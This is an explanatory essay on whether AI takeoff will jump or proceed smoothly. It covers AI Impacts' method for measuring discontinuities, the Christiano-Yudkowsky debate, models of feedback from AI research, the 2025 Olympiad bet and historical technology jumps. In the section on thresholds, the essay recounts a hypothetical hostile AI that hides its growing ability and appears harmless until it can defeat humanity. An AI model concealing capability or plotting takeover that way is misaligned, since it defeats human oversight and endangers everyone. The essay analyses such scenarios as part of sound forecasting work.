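# Will AI Progress Jump or Proceed Smoothly? The Evidence, and What Comparisons with the Brain Can Show

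## What counts as a jump in AI progress

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some researchers expect a sudden jump, perhaps over days, with little warning from earlier trends. Others expect fast but gradual progress that people can follow as it happens. Both camps appeal to theory, the history of technology and experiments with AI systems. Many arguments for a jump also cite the human brain, which is much like an ape's even though humans have achieved far more. This evidence is of little use without an agreed meaning for "jump", and people have used the word for several different things.

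### Where the dispute came from

The idea that machines might improve themselves at a runaway pace goes back at least to the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". This process, in which AI improves the research that produces better AI, is now called recursive self-improvement, or feedback from AI research.

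In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog over how abruptly AI would advance. In *AI Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) restated Yudkowsky's case to check that he had understood it. On this account, a machine's intelligence should grow faster than a brain's because a machine can change more of its own parts. Whichever grows faster eventually wins, and with a large enough advantage a single computer could go from below human intelligence to taking over the world in a few days. Yudkowsky answered that when a system's improvements feed back into its ability to improve, its progress stays flat below some threshold and shoots up ("FOOM") above it.

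Hanson thought history made it unlikely that a small project in a basement could overtake the rest of the world in a weekend. Dozens of influences on growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but in *Foom Debate, Again* he counted only three occasions on which overall growth rose greatly, suddenly and lastingly: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. He still expected a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he wrote that human-level machine intelligence could well bring it about.

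The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) named three speeds of takeoff: slow, lasting decades or centuries; moderate, lasting months or years; and fast, lasting minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, then took up the gradualist side. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues for a continuous acceleration spread across many actors rather than a breakthrough within a small group, mainly because somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of a thing first. He and Yudkowsky debated the matter at length in 2021. Neither position was absolute. Christiano, for example, still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

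Whether AI progress jumps or proceeds smoothly affects how much warning people get. If AI improves gradually, governments and companies will see the change coming, and researchers can test systems somewhat below human ability and learn from what goes wrong. A sudden jump may leave no chance for such tests, so safety methods would have to work the first time, and developers would have to prepare them while conventional opinion still held that powerful AI was decades away.

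Whether AI progress jumps also affects who ends up in control. Gradual progress leaves the outcome to many competing states and firms, while a jump might give whoever made it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else can effectively resist. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) holds that such an advantage arguably requires a large jump. This is only arguable because fast growth can also widen a lead without a jump. Suppose capability grows smoothly and one group is six months ahead of its rivals. If capability triples every year, the group leads by a factor of about 1.7. If capability grows a hundredfold every year, it leads by a factor of ten.

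### How to size a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, has the most usable definition. A discontinuity, or jump, occurs when a particular advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from its past trend. The group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. It divides the gain by that yearly rate and subtracts the years that actually passed.

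If a test score that has been rising 5 points a year gains 60 points in a single year, it has made 12 years of progress at the old rate in one year. The jump is therefore 11 years, or 55 points above the trend. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years a substantial discontinuity and one of at least a hundred years a large one, so this hypothetical jump is just big enough to count as substantial. AI Impacts put the 2007 jump in computer chess at a bit over five years of earlier progress.

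When growth is exponential, the unit of progress is the doubling. If a quantity that used to double every two years grows eightfold in one year, it has doubled three times. That is six years' progress in one year, so the jump is five years. The size of the jump can depend a lot on which kind of curve is judged to describe past progress. AI Impacts leaves that choice to the researcher, with a lean towards exponential curves in ambiguous cases.

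Measuring jumps against the past rate of progress has some odd consequences. The same gain counts as a larger jump when earlier progress was slower, so the same 60 points on a trend of half a point a year would be a jump of 119 years. If there was no earlier progress, the jump is infinite. AI Impacts gives the example of a brand of scooter, whose numbers went from zero to one on the first day of production, and treats such cases separately because every new thing has a first instance. This exclusion matters for AI because every system may score zero on a new test at first. The method also doesn't count catching up as a jump, so if a measure stands still for a century and then makes all of the century's expected progress at once, the calculated jump is zero.

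When the record is noisy or sparse, a new point will often miss any line drawn through the old ones. AI Impacts therefore calls a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

### Jumps, slopes, smooth growth and surprises

A jump is easy to confuse with other kinds of rapid change. The table shows three paths for an invented score that has been rising 5 points a year and now stands at 100. In one column, it jumps by 60 points and then returns to rising 5 points a year. In the next, it rises 15 points a year from then on. In the last, each year's gain is 50% larger than the previous year's.

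| Year | Old trend | Jump | Change of slope | Smooth acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 160 | 115 | 108 |
| 2 | 110 | 165 | 130 | 119 |
| 3 | 115 | 170 | 145 | 136 |
| 4 | 120 | 175 | 160 | 161 |
| 5 | 125 | 180 | 175 | 199 |
| 6 | 130 | 185 | 190 | 256 |

A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with no jump at the moment it begins. After one year the score in that column is only two years ahead of the old trend, which could be mistaken for luck. After six years it is 12 years ahead and has passed the score that jumped. Yearly checks would have given several years' notice, while checking only at the start and in year six would have shown a 12-year jump. Whether people think they saw a jump or a change of slope can therefore depend on how often they measure. It also takes time to recognise a new slope. AI Impacts generally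 keeps the old trend after one surprising point and adopts the faster one only after two in a row.

Fast but smooth growth can end up higher than either. In the last column no single year departs much from the year before, yet by year six the score is 126 points above the old line. Feedback from AI research would most naturally produce this kind of curve. AI Impacts doesn't call such feedback a discontinuity in the strict sense, because each step is only a little faster than the last, but it grants that a quick enough version would look much like one to the people living through it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year but which people can measure only vaguely. Somebody publishes a minor paper the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely the year it goes from 66 to 200, even though the rate of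 progress is the same in both years.

Surprise differs from all of these because it depends on what forecasters expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes a large survey of experts whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken one year before. That shift was in opinion, which can change suddenly even when progress is smooth, if people haven't been tracking it. A jump can also be expected, since a company about to train a far larger system than any before it may see one coming months ahead. Monitoring is therefore better based on the measures themselves, and the RAND study recommends systems that can detect discontinuities rather than just extrapolate trends.

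### A jump on which measure?

The same event can be a jump on one measure and little or no change on another. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the first ones were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram. But an army that wants to destroy things cheaply cares about explosive power per dollar, as Grace (2015) pointed out in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, and the bomb brought no clear gain on that measure. In 2014 dollars, the explosive power of a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 from TNT itself, $5,600 from ammonium nitrate, and $16,800 from an early atomic bomb, or $111,000 with a share of the bomb's development costs. The comparison is rough because the conventional prices cover only the explosive material, and finished bombs cost more, perhaps much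 more. Even so, AI Impacts found nothing to suggest a leap in cost-effectiveness comparable to the leap in power per kilogram.

AI has its own technical and economic measures, and understanding the technical ones requires some idea of how the systems work. Most of today's leading systems are language models, which handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic that adjusts the numbers based on the surrounding text. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token. The model adds that token to the text and starts again, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred forward passes.

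Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right tokens more probable. The result is a base model. Its pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. The loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Using natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39, and a model that always gives it a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69.

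Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this to produce reasoning models, which write a long stretch of intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps in sequence. Writing down a partial result lets the model read it and build on it in later passes.

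A jump could appear at one of these stages without appearing at the others. Better reinforcement learning could raise a model's mathematics scores by years' worth of progress at once without changing its pretraining loss, which is measured on the base model. Economic measures are even further removed, because firms have to adopt a system before it changes what the world produces. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, experts put the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years after their date for machines outperforming humans at every task. Some of that gap comes from how the survey framed its questions, but it is still a reason not to infer economic effects directly from technical trends.

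By Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows nearly 3 percent a year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100 percent, so even a slow takeoff would involve growth far above today's rate. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* checked past growth in the same way and found only two apparent exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture.

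"Slow" here is relative. *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, works through a simple case in which AI can do any human work and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from one to three times human output, which takes the total from two to four times human output. Over the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to match human output, which, with a little human growth, also doubles the total. This takeoff counts as slow under the test and moderate under Bostrom's labels, although AI goes from about 1 percent of human output to 300 percent in five years.

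The result changes if AI output grows faster. If it rises tenfold every year, total output begins its first one-year doubling when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. Total output will have grown by perhaps a quarter over the preceding four years. This fails Christiano's test and so counts as a fast takeoff, even though the curve is smooth throughout.

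## Theoretical arguments for and against a sudden jump

Christiano expects gradual progress mainly because somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first. This reason matters only if the worse version is itself useful. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky agreed that precursors nearly always exist but denied that they must have had nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile of uranium and graphite could almost sustain one, but every reaction in it still died out. The arguments for a jump give different reasons why AI might be more like that reactor than like ships or computers, which improved in many small steps.

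### One missing insight

If general intelligence depends on a simple idea that nobody has found yet, and a system using it would be far more capable than any earlier system, then AI will jump well above its past trend when someone finds the idea.

AI Impacts lists some reasons people suspect that the idea is simple. One is that a large class of intellectual work may require little more than the mental moves used in the board game Go and some way of handling many different contexts. The argument for a jump depends equally on the idea still being missing. If deep learning, the method behind today's language models, already contains it, developers mostly need more hardware and some adjustments, and hardware usually accumulates gradually.

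Copying could make such a jump larger, but only if the first copy is already far better than what it replaces. Developing an advanced AI takes years, while running a thousand copies of it takes only chips. AI Impacts doesn't think copying can cause a jump by itself, because all software can be copied this easily. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that is only slightly worse.

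Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, made an especially strong version of the one-insight argument in 2025. He expects brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that uses the human brain's learning algorithms, to get far beyond human ability, which he thinks language models will never do. His main evidence is the brain's cortex, which he regards as proof that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists. He guesses that once this kind of AI does anything impressive, researchers will need no more than 30 person-years of work to take it far beyond human ability. By his account, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models reach that level, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks the step would take two years at most, and that a single training run might be enough.

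AI Impacts replies that large jumps have been rare even though people have invented many simple things. Someone who expects a jump in AI would have to show both that intelligence is unusually simple for an invention and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

Christiano replied that people have an incentive to look hard for valuable ideas, so they tend to find them early, while the ideas are still worth only a little. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the world's best Go players and was far stronger than earlier programs. Christiano answered that few people had worked seriously on computer Go before DeepMind put a large team on it, and that the jump still amounted to only a few years of progress. He expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars before AI transformed the world, and thought a field of that size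 would leave few problems so neglected. Yudkowsky still disagreed, because he thought a crowded field can contain one group that knows how to do something the others don't. DeepMind had also surprised specialists in protein structure with its program AlphaFold 2, and he attributed this to the company's rare skill at combining ideas that were already available to everyone.

Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook a very profitable breakthrough for years, but he lists some that they did overlook: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a better-shaped baseball bat that appeared in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Most of these are weak parallels to AI, since no large industry was spending billions of dollars a year to improve suitcases, for example.

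His parallel with the Riemann hypothesis is better. This conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed dates from 1859, and nobody had proved it when Byrnes wrote, even though a proof would bring a million dollars and lasting fame. He concluded that large rewards don't guarantee a quick discovery. A long search also doesn't mean that the answer must be complicated, since many proofs that were hard to find look elegant afterwards.

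AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Strongly motivated people had failed to prove it for 167 years, which still supports Byrnes's main point. But AI's role in the proof counts against his expectation that language models would assist the search for a new kind of AI only as software libraries and search engines do. An AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis is a much stronger research tool than that, so if an insight is missing, AI may well help find it. The discovery would then come when AI was already visibly powerful, and probably from a well-equipped laboratory rather than a small group that nobody was watching. Byrnes has said that he wouldn't much mind being wrong about who finds the idea, because he is worried about how fast AI would improve afterwards.

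The parallel is also weak because a proof with a hole in it doesn't establish its theorem, whereas an AI with part of the right design may still be useful. If so, people would see weaker versions before the strong one.

### Thresholds of usefulness

A jump in what AI can accomplish might not need any new insight. Suppose boats get a little better every year. For a long time none can reach the next island, and then one can, so smooth technical progress suddenly changes where people can go. AI might also cross a point at which a slightly better system is far more valuable or dangerous.

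AI Impacts responds with a hypothetical example. Suppose existing guns fire at 100 metres per second, and a gun that fires at just over 500 would be a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under 500. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun, and if they succeeded, the speed of guns would jump. But buyers would also pay nearly a hundred times as much for it, so the value they get per dollar would hardly change. People put effort into pursuing an expected gain until that effort has used up much of it, which is a reason to expect smoother progress in economic value than in technical performance. AI Impacts doesn't know how well history supports this reasoning, but the first nuclear weapons fit it, since they brought a jump in power per kilogram but not clearly in power per dollar.

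The reasoning works only if manufacturers know where the threshold is. Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows this for AI, because researchers can extrapolate how well language models will predict text but can't say at what level of prediction a model could invent a superweapon. Christiano replied that he was willing to forecast gradual change in other measures too, such as the money AI earns, the jobs it does or its scores on tests, and that Yudkowsky should propose a better measure if he thought all of these were wrong.

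The gun example also allows for a jump in firing speed. Buyers may care mostly about value for money, but someone facing the gun cares about how fast it fires. Likewise, an AI that suddenly became able to break into any computer would be alarming even if it had been very expensive to develop. So the reply is a stronger argument against a jump in economic output than against a jump in dangerous abilities.

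AI Impacts considers whether human ability is a threshold. People do most of the world's intellectual work, so an AI slightly better than people might be worth far more than one slightly worse. But people differ greatly in skill, and AI's strengths differ from theirs, so AI overtakes different people at different tasks and times.

A related argument starts from those uneven strengths. A self-driving car has to be good enough at every part of driving before it can replace a driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could therefore jump when such cars become common. But people can usually use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already do with computer navigation. AI Impacts grants that this doesn't work for every skill. A human driver can't make use of a computer's very fast reactions if the computer steers badly.

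Yudkowsky gave two more reasons why smooth progress in the technology might look sudden from outside. One is that regulation can keep self-driving cars off the roads and new medicines off the market for years, so useful AI might have little effect on the economy until an AI arrived that could act without permission. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would block everything. He expected that some would let AI improve factories, solar panels, robots and data centres.

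The other reason is deception. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of a hostile AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity, its best plan is to appear harmless for a year. Its ability would grow smoothly, but people would see a period of disappointing progress and then a disaster, without the warning that smooth progress is supposed to give them. This scenario requires an AI that already has a hostile goal and can hide its ability from everyone who tests it.

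### What would slow progress down?

Gradualists doubt that AI will reach human level and then quickly move far beyond it. An AI can think faster than a person, run on more hardware and copy itself, but gradualists expect developers to use these advantages as early as they can. The first AI to match human results might therefore be a clumsy system that makes up for its faults with enormous speed and scale. It would already be using the advantages that were supposed to take it far beyond people.

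Byrnes accepts that this could be true of any one advantage. If more speed is an easy source of ability, speed won't be what holds AI back. But for progress to be smooth, something else must hold it back, and gradualists can't say "something else" about every ingredient. They need a bottleneck that lets the new kind of AI do impressive things but keeps it from going far beyond human ability, even after hundreds of person-years of work, and Byrnes can't think of one.

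Limited computing power is the most obvious thing that might prevent a sudden jump. Today's largest models need huge data centres, which take years to build, so developers can increase the scale of training only so fast. Byrnes rejects this argument for brain-like AGI because he guesses that training it to human level would take a thousandth of the computation used for the largest language models in 2022. A single chip from a gaming computer might be enough. If he is right, anyone with a few good chips could train such an AI as soon as they knew how.

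His critics doubt that such an efficient system would come first, though they don't dispute that it is possible. Early versions of a new method are usually wasteful. If the first version needed a thousand times as much computation as a human brain, it could run in a large data centre long before it could run on a gaming chip, and it could do much useful work while researchers made it more efficient. Developers could also combine it with language models, which would make it part of the existing trend.

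Another possible bottleneck is the time it takes to find many separate improvements. Even a simple core might consist of 20 ideas, each hard to find and each making AI somewhat better. The basic method behind today's language models could be described in a short guide, but researchers took many years to get from the first neural networks to current systems.

Byrnes replies that early versions of brain-like AGI won't seem impressive next to language models, so the approach will attract little money or attention until it can do things that language models can't. He thinks most of the ideas will be in place by then. He compares this progress to that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games only by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human was hard, but going far beyond that took little extra work.

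The same example gives Byrnes's critics some support. One of them estimated from the published results of a closely related program that going from a skilled player to one far above any human took between 30 and 300 times as much computation. If developers could increase their computing power only fourfold a year, an increase of that size would take between two and a half and four years. But companies have already built large data centres for language models, and they could switch these to a promising new method within weeks. Limited computing power is therefore a good argument against Byrnes's view for language models, which already use most of what is available, but a much weaker one for a new method that starts out small.

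Byrnes's demand is fair, and gradualists can meet it for the kind of AI that exists. For a kind that nobody has built, both sides are guessing how much computation and how many ideas it will need. The more common pattern favors his critics, since most methods start out inefficient and improve over years.

### Feedback from AI research

Yudkowsky has long argued that feedback from AI research must eventually make progress explode. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected the power of computer chips to keep doubling about every year and a half, even after machines surpassed people. Yudkowsky objected that minds thinking a million times as fast as ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be strange if they still took a year and a half to design the next chip.

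Christiano agrees that this feedback could lead to runaway growth, but he denies that the growth has to begin with a jump, because before an AI is great at improving AI, an earlier one will be mediocre at it. A small mathematical model shows how growth can run away without starting with a jump.

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips. Let R be all the research that anyone has done on it so far. Assume that

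A = R^r

where the number r measures the returns to research. If r is 2, doubling the total amount of research makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, doubling it makes the software only about 1.4 times as good. Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that research accumulates at a speed equal to the level of the software:

dR/dt = A

The proportional growth rate of A is r times the proportional growth rate of R, which is r·A/R. Since R equals A^(1/r), this comes to

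growth rate of A = r·A^(1 − 1/r)

If r is greater than 1, the exponent is positive, so growth speeds up as the software improves. If r is less than 1, growth slows down, and if r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. Each doubling of the software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table gives an example in which the first doubling takes a year.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
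|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14.5 years | 53.5 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 1.5 months | 4.4 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 19 days | 3.4 years |

With r at 1.5, the formula makes the software level infinite after about 4.8 years. That can't happen, so some limit outside the model would have to slow growth before then. Until it does, growth becomes extremely fast without a jump. If the software level starts at 1, it reaches 2, 5, 18 and 187 at the end of each of the next four years. The software improves more than tenfold in the last of those years, but by AI Impacts' measure of jumps, that puts it less than a year ahead of where it would have been at the previous year's rate.

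Yudkowsky objected that a small change can abruptly alter how feedback of this kind behaves. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, but if it leads to 1.001, the reaction keeps growing.

But the difference takes many generations to show. After a hundred generations, one population of neutrons has shrunk by about 10 percent and the other has grown by about 10 percent. After ten thousand, the first has almost vanished and the second is about 22,000 times its original size. A reactor can seem to change suddenly because neutron generations are so short, whereas generations of AI research have so far taken months. In the model above, moving r from just below 1 to just above it makes little difference at first. After ten doublings, the next one takes about 7 percent longer than the first if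 r is 0.99, and about 7 percent less time if r is 1.01.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* raises a different doubt about the comparison. Discoveries don't disappear as neutrons do, so any AI that can keep finding improvements will eventually make significant progress. The pace depends on whether each discovery makes the next one come sooner, because the AI is now smarter, or later, because it has already made the easy discoveries. The number r expresses the balance between these two effects.

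A jump could still occur at the start of the feedback. Christiano said a very sudden takeoff would be likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI in AI research for a long time and then one day began. The same might happen if human researchers remained a bottleneck until the end. Suppose AI does 99 percent of the work almost instantly, but people still have to do the remaining 1 percent at their usual speed. Research then goes a hundred times as fast as before, and automating the last 1 percent removes that limit. Christiano, however, expects the human share to shrink gradually and people to be unimportant to the process by the time they leave it.

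*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also addresses this issue, in more detail. In its model, AI increases research capacity by getting more out of each chip and by taking over tasks that only people could do. The slower of the two sets the long-run pace. AI research explodes if and only if the resulting returns, r*, are greater than 1. So even vast gains in software efficiency will not cause an explosion if AI takes over the remaining human tasks too slowly.

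AI Impacts was unpersuaded by the feedback argument because feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast and lasting enough to dominate the world, but it said that quantitative evidence of strong feedback could change its view. Researchers have since tried to measure r, usually by comparing how fast software has improved with how much research went into it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews the earlier attempts. It treats r as the ratio λ/β, where λ measures how much progress speeds up when more research goes on at once and β measures how fast improvements get harder to find. The most detailed evidence, from Ege Erdil and colleagues in 2024, suggested that returns might be high enough for growth to keep accelerating, but it wasn't conclusive.

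More recent estimates of r are above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) discusses work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. In the simple model, all of these would produce an explosion, but the tenth doubling would take four months if r is 1.2 and 19 days if it is 1.9.

These estimates depend on limited data and simplified models, and r may fall as research goes on. Each improvement can be made only once, and AI researchers have already made some of the easiest ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and better balancing a model's size with the amount of text it learns from. The simple model also assumes that doubling research effort doubles the speed of research. If twice the effort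 gave only about 1.4 times the speed, because researchers got in each other's way or repeated each other's work, then with r at 1.5 each doubling would take 0.89 times as long as the last instead of 0.79.

The biggest objection is that research needs computing power as well as thought. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and better software doesn't create more chips. Suppose that an improvement takes six months of thinking and six months of experiments. If AI makes the thinking a thousand times faster and nothing else changes, the improvement still takes just over six months. AI might choose its experiments more cleverly or learn more from small ones, but that would have to make up for a large shortage of hardware.

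The evidence on whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion is mixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the little data available suggests it can't if the computation needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether it does. Shortages of data could slow some fields much more than others, and there is no direct evidence on how heavily research depends on steps that simply take time. The paper still concludes that an explosion from software alone is consistent with what researchers know.

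So feedback from AI research is a good reason to think that progress could become very fast, but not to expect a jump. This distinction may not be very reassuring. During the debate, Christiano sketched a case in which AI doubles the speed of AI research, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. This is smooth in the model's sense, but each doubling takes half as long as the last, so progress accelerates faster than it does for any value of r in the table.

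### A forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of their debate looking for a prediction they disagreed on that could be tested before AI transformed the world. This was difficult because Yudkowsky expected fairly ordinary progress until shortly before that point. They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a two-day contest in which the world's best school students try to solve six hard problems.

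In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to win gold under the contest's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4 percent. He thought gold was likelier because it can depend on luck. In some years four of the six problems are enough for gold, and some kinds of problem are much easier for machines than for people.

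Shortly before the July 2025 International Math Olympiad, no AI had achieved a gold-medal score, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that both companies then did. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to an announcement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that the model could not solve problem six, usually the hardest. Christiano confirmed that the gold forecast had come true.

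Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so it favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of two. Someone who had trusted them equally would now give his view two-thirds of the weight. Both men had thought gold less likely than not, so if no AI had won it, that result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1. The factor of two is probably too high, because neither had studied the question for long, and Christiano wrote that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much either way.

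The result is also weak evidence about jumps. Christiano pointed out in advance that there was almost no earlier trend in AI's Olympiad performance to extrapolate, that companies had invested little in proving theorems, and that the skill had little economic value. His argument for smooth progress is about crowded and profitable fields, and Olympiad mathematics wasn't one. He also gave bronze or silver perhaps a 20 percent chance, considerably more than he gave gold. Google's AI did reach the silver standard in 2024, so a slightly worse version came one year before gold.

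Christiano had nevertheless said that an AI gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. He would take it as a sign that progress depends more on engineering effort and what people choose to work on, and less on the steady growth of models. If that is right, a company that puts serious effort into a neglected skill could improve it very quickly, even while the underlying technology advances at its usual pace.

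## How often technologies have jumped in the past

AI Impacts answered the one-insight argument by noting that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have still been rare. The group spent several years studying how rare. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that, across 38 trends, ten events each put some measure more than a century ahead of its past trend. Ordinary uncertainty about the trend doesn't explain these jumps.

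### How the study worked

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Its researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. For each suggestion they pursued, they looked for measures that people might care about and that had usable historical data. If someone suggested that fishing hooks had suddenly become stronger, the researchers might look at data on the hooks' strength, their cost or the number of fish each one catches. They left out measures contrived to contain a jump, such as one shop's weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street.

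At each point in a trend, a researcher decided how far back the current trend went and whether it was linear or exponential. The researcher then calculated the average rate of progress between the first and last points of that stretch and used it to convert the size of any jump into years of progress. Finally, someone judged whether the jump clearly departed from an established trend.

That last judgement matters a lot. Grace doesn't count Columbus's second Atlantic crossing among the clear cases, although it was so much faster than his first that it works out as a jump of 1,465 years of progress at the previous rate. His crew now had experience, and this time they intended to reach the place where they landed.

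In all, 63 events produced a jump of at least ten years. Ten produced clear jumps of more than a hundred years, and another five produced clear jumps of between ten and a hundred. The other 48 were also at least ten years ahead, and often a hundred, but their past trends were too unclear for this to be remarkable. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated in 2020, also counts by trend. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years, 15 had one of a hundred years, and 12 had a clear one of a hundred years. These are the ten events behind the large, clear jumps:

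| Date | Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1850s | SS *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
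| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

### Bombs, planes and chess programs

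Explosives can be rated by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, the best rating doubled twice, from roughly 0.5 to 2. Fat Man, one of the first nuclear bombs, scored about 4,500, which is another eleven doublings. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 500 years, that increase would have taken about 5,500 years. AI Impacts estimates 7,000 years from its fuller data, and more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

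In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) traces this jump to physics. Nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and there is a wide gap between the strongest chemical fuels and the weakest nuclear ones. But such a gap doesn't have to cause a jump. Jet engines can drive a car much faster than piston engines can, yet the first jet cars to break the old records did so only narrowly, and jet cars then kept improving. Grace argues that nuclear bombs couldn't start out weak in the same way, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

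Some nuclear weapons are weak, as one reader objected, including an American one with the force of only 10 tons of TNT. But that bomb was also very small, so its power per kilogram was much closer to that of other nuclear weapons. The first bombs brought no clear gain in power per dollar, though later ones seem to have brought one. AI Impacts very roughly estimates that explosive power equal to a ton of TNT cost $16,800 with an early bomb and about $400 under an American plan from 2013.

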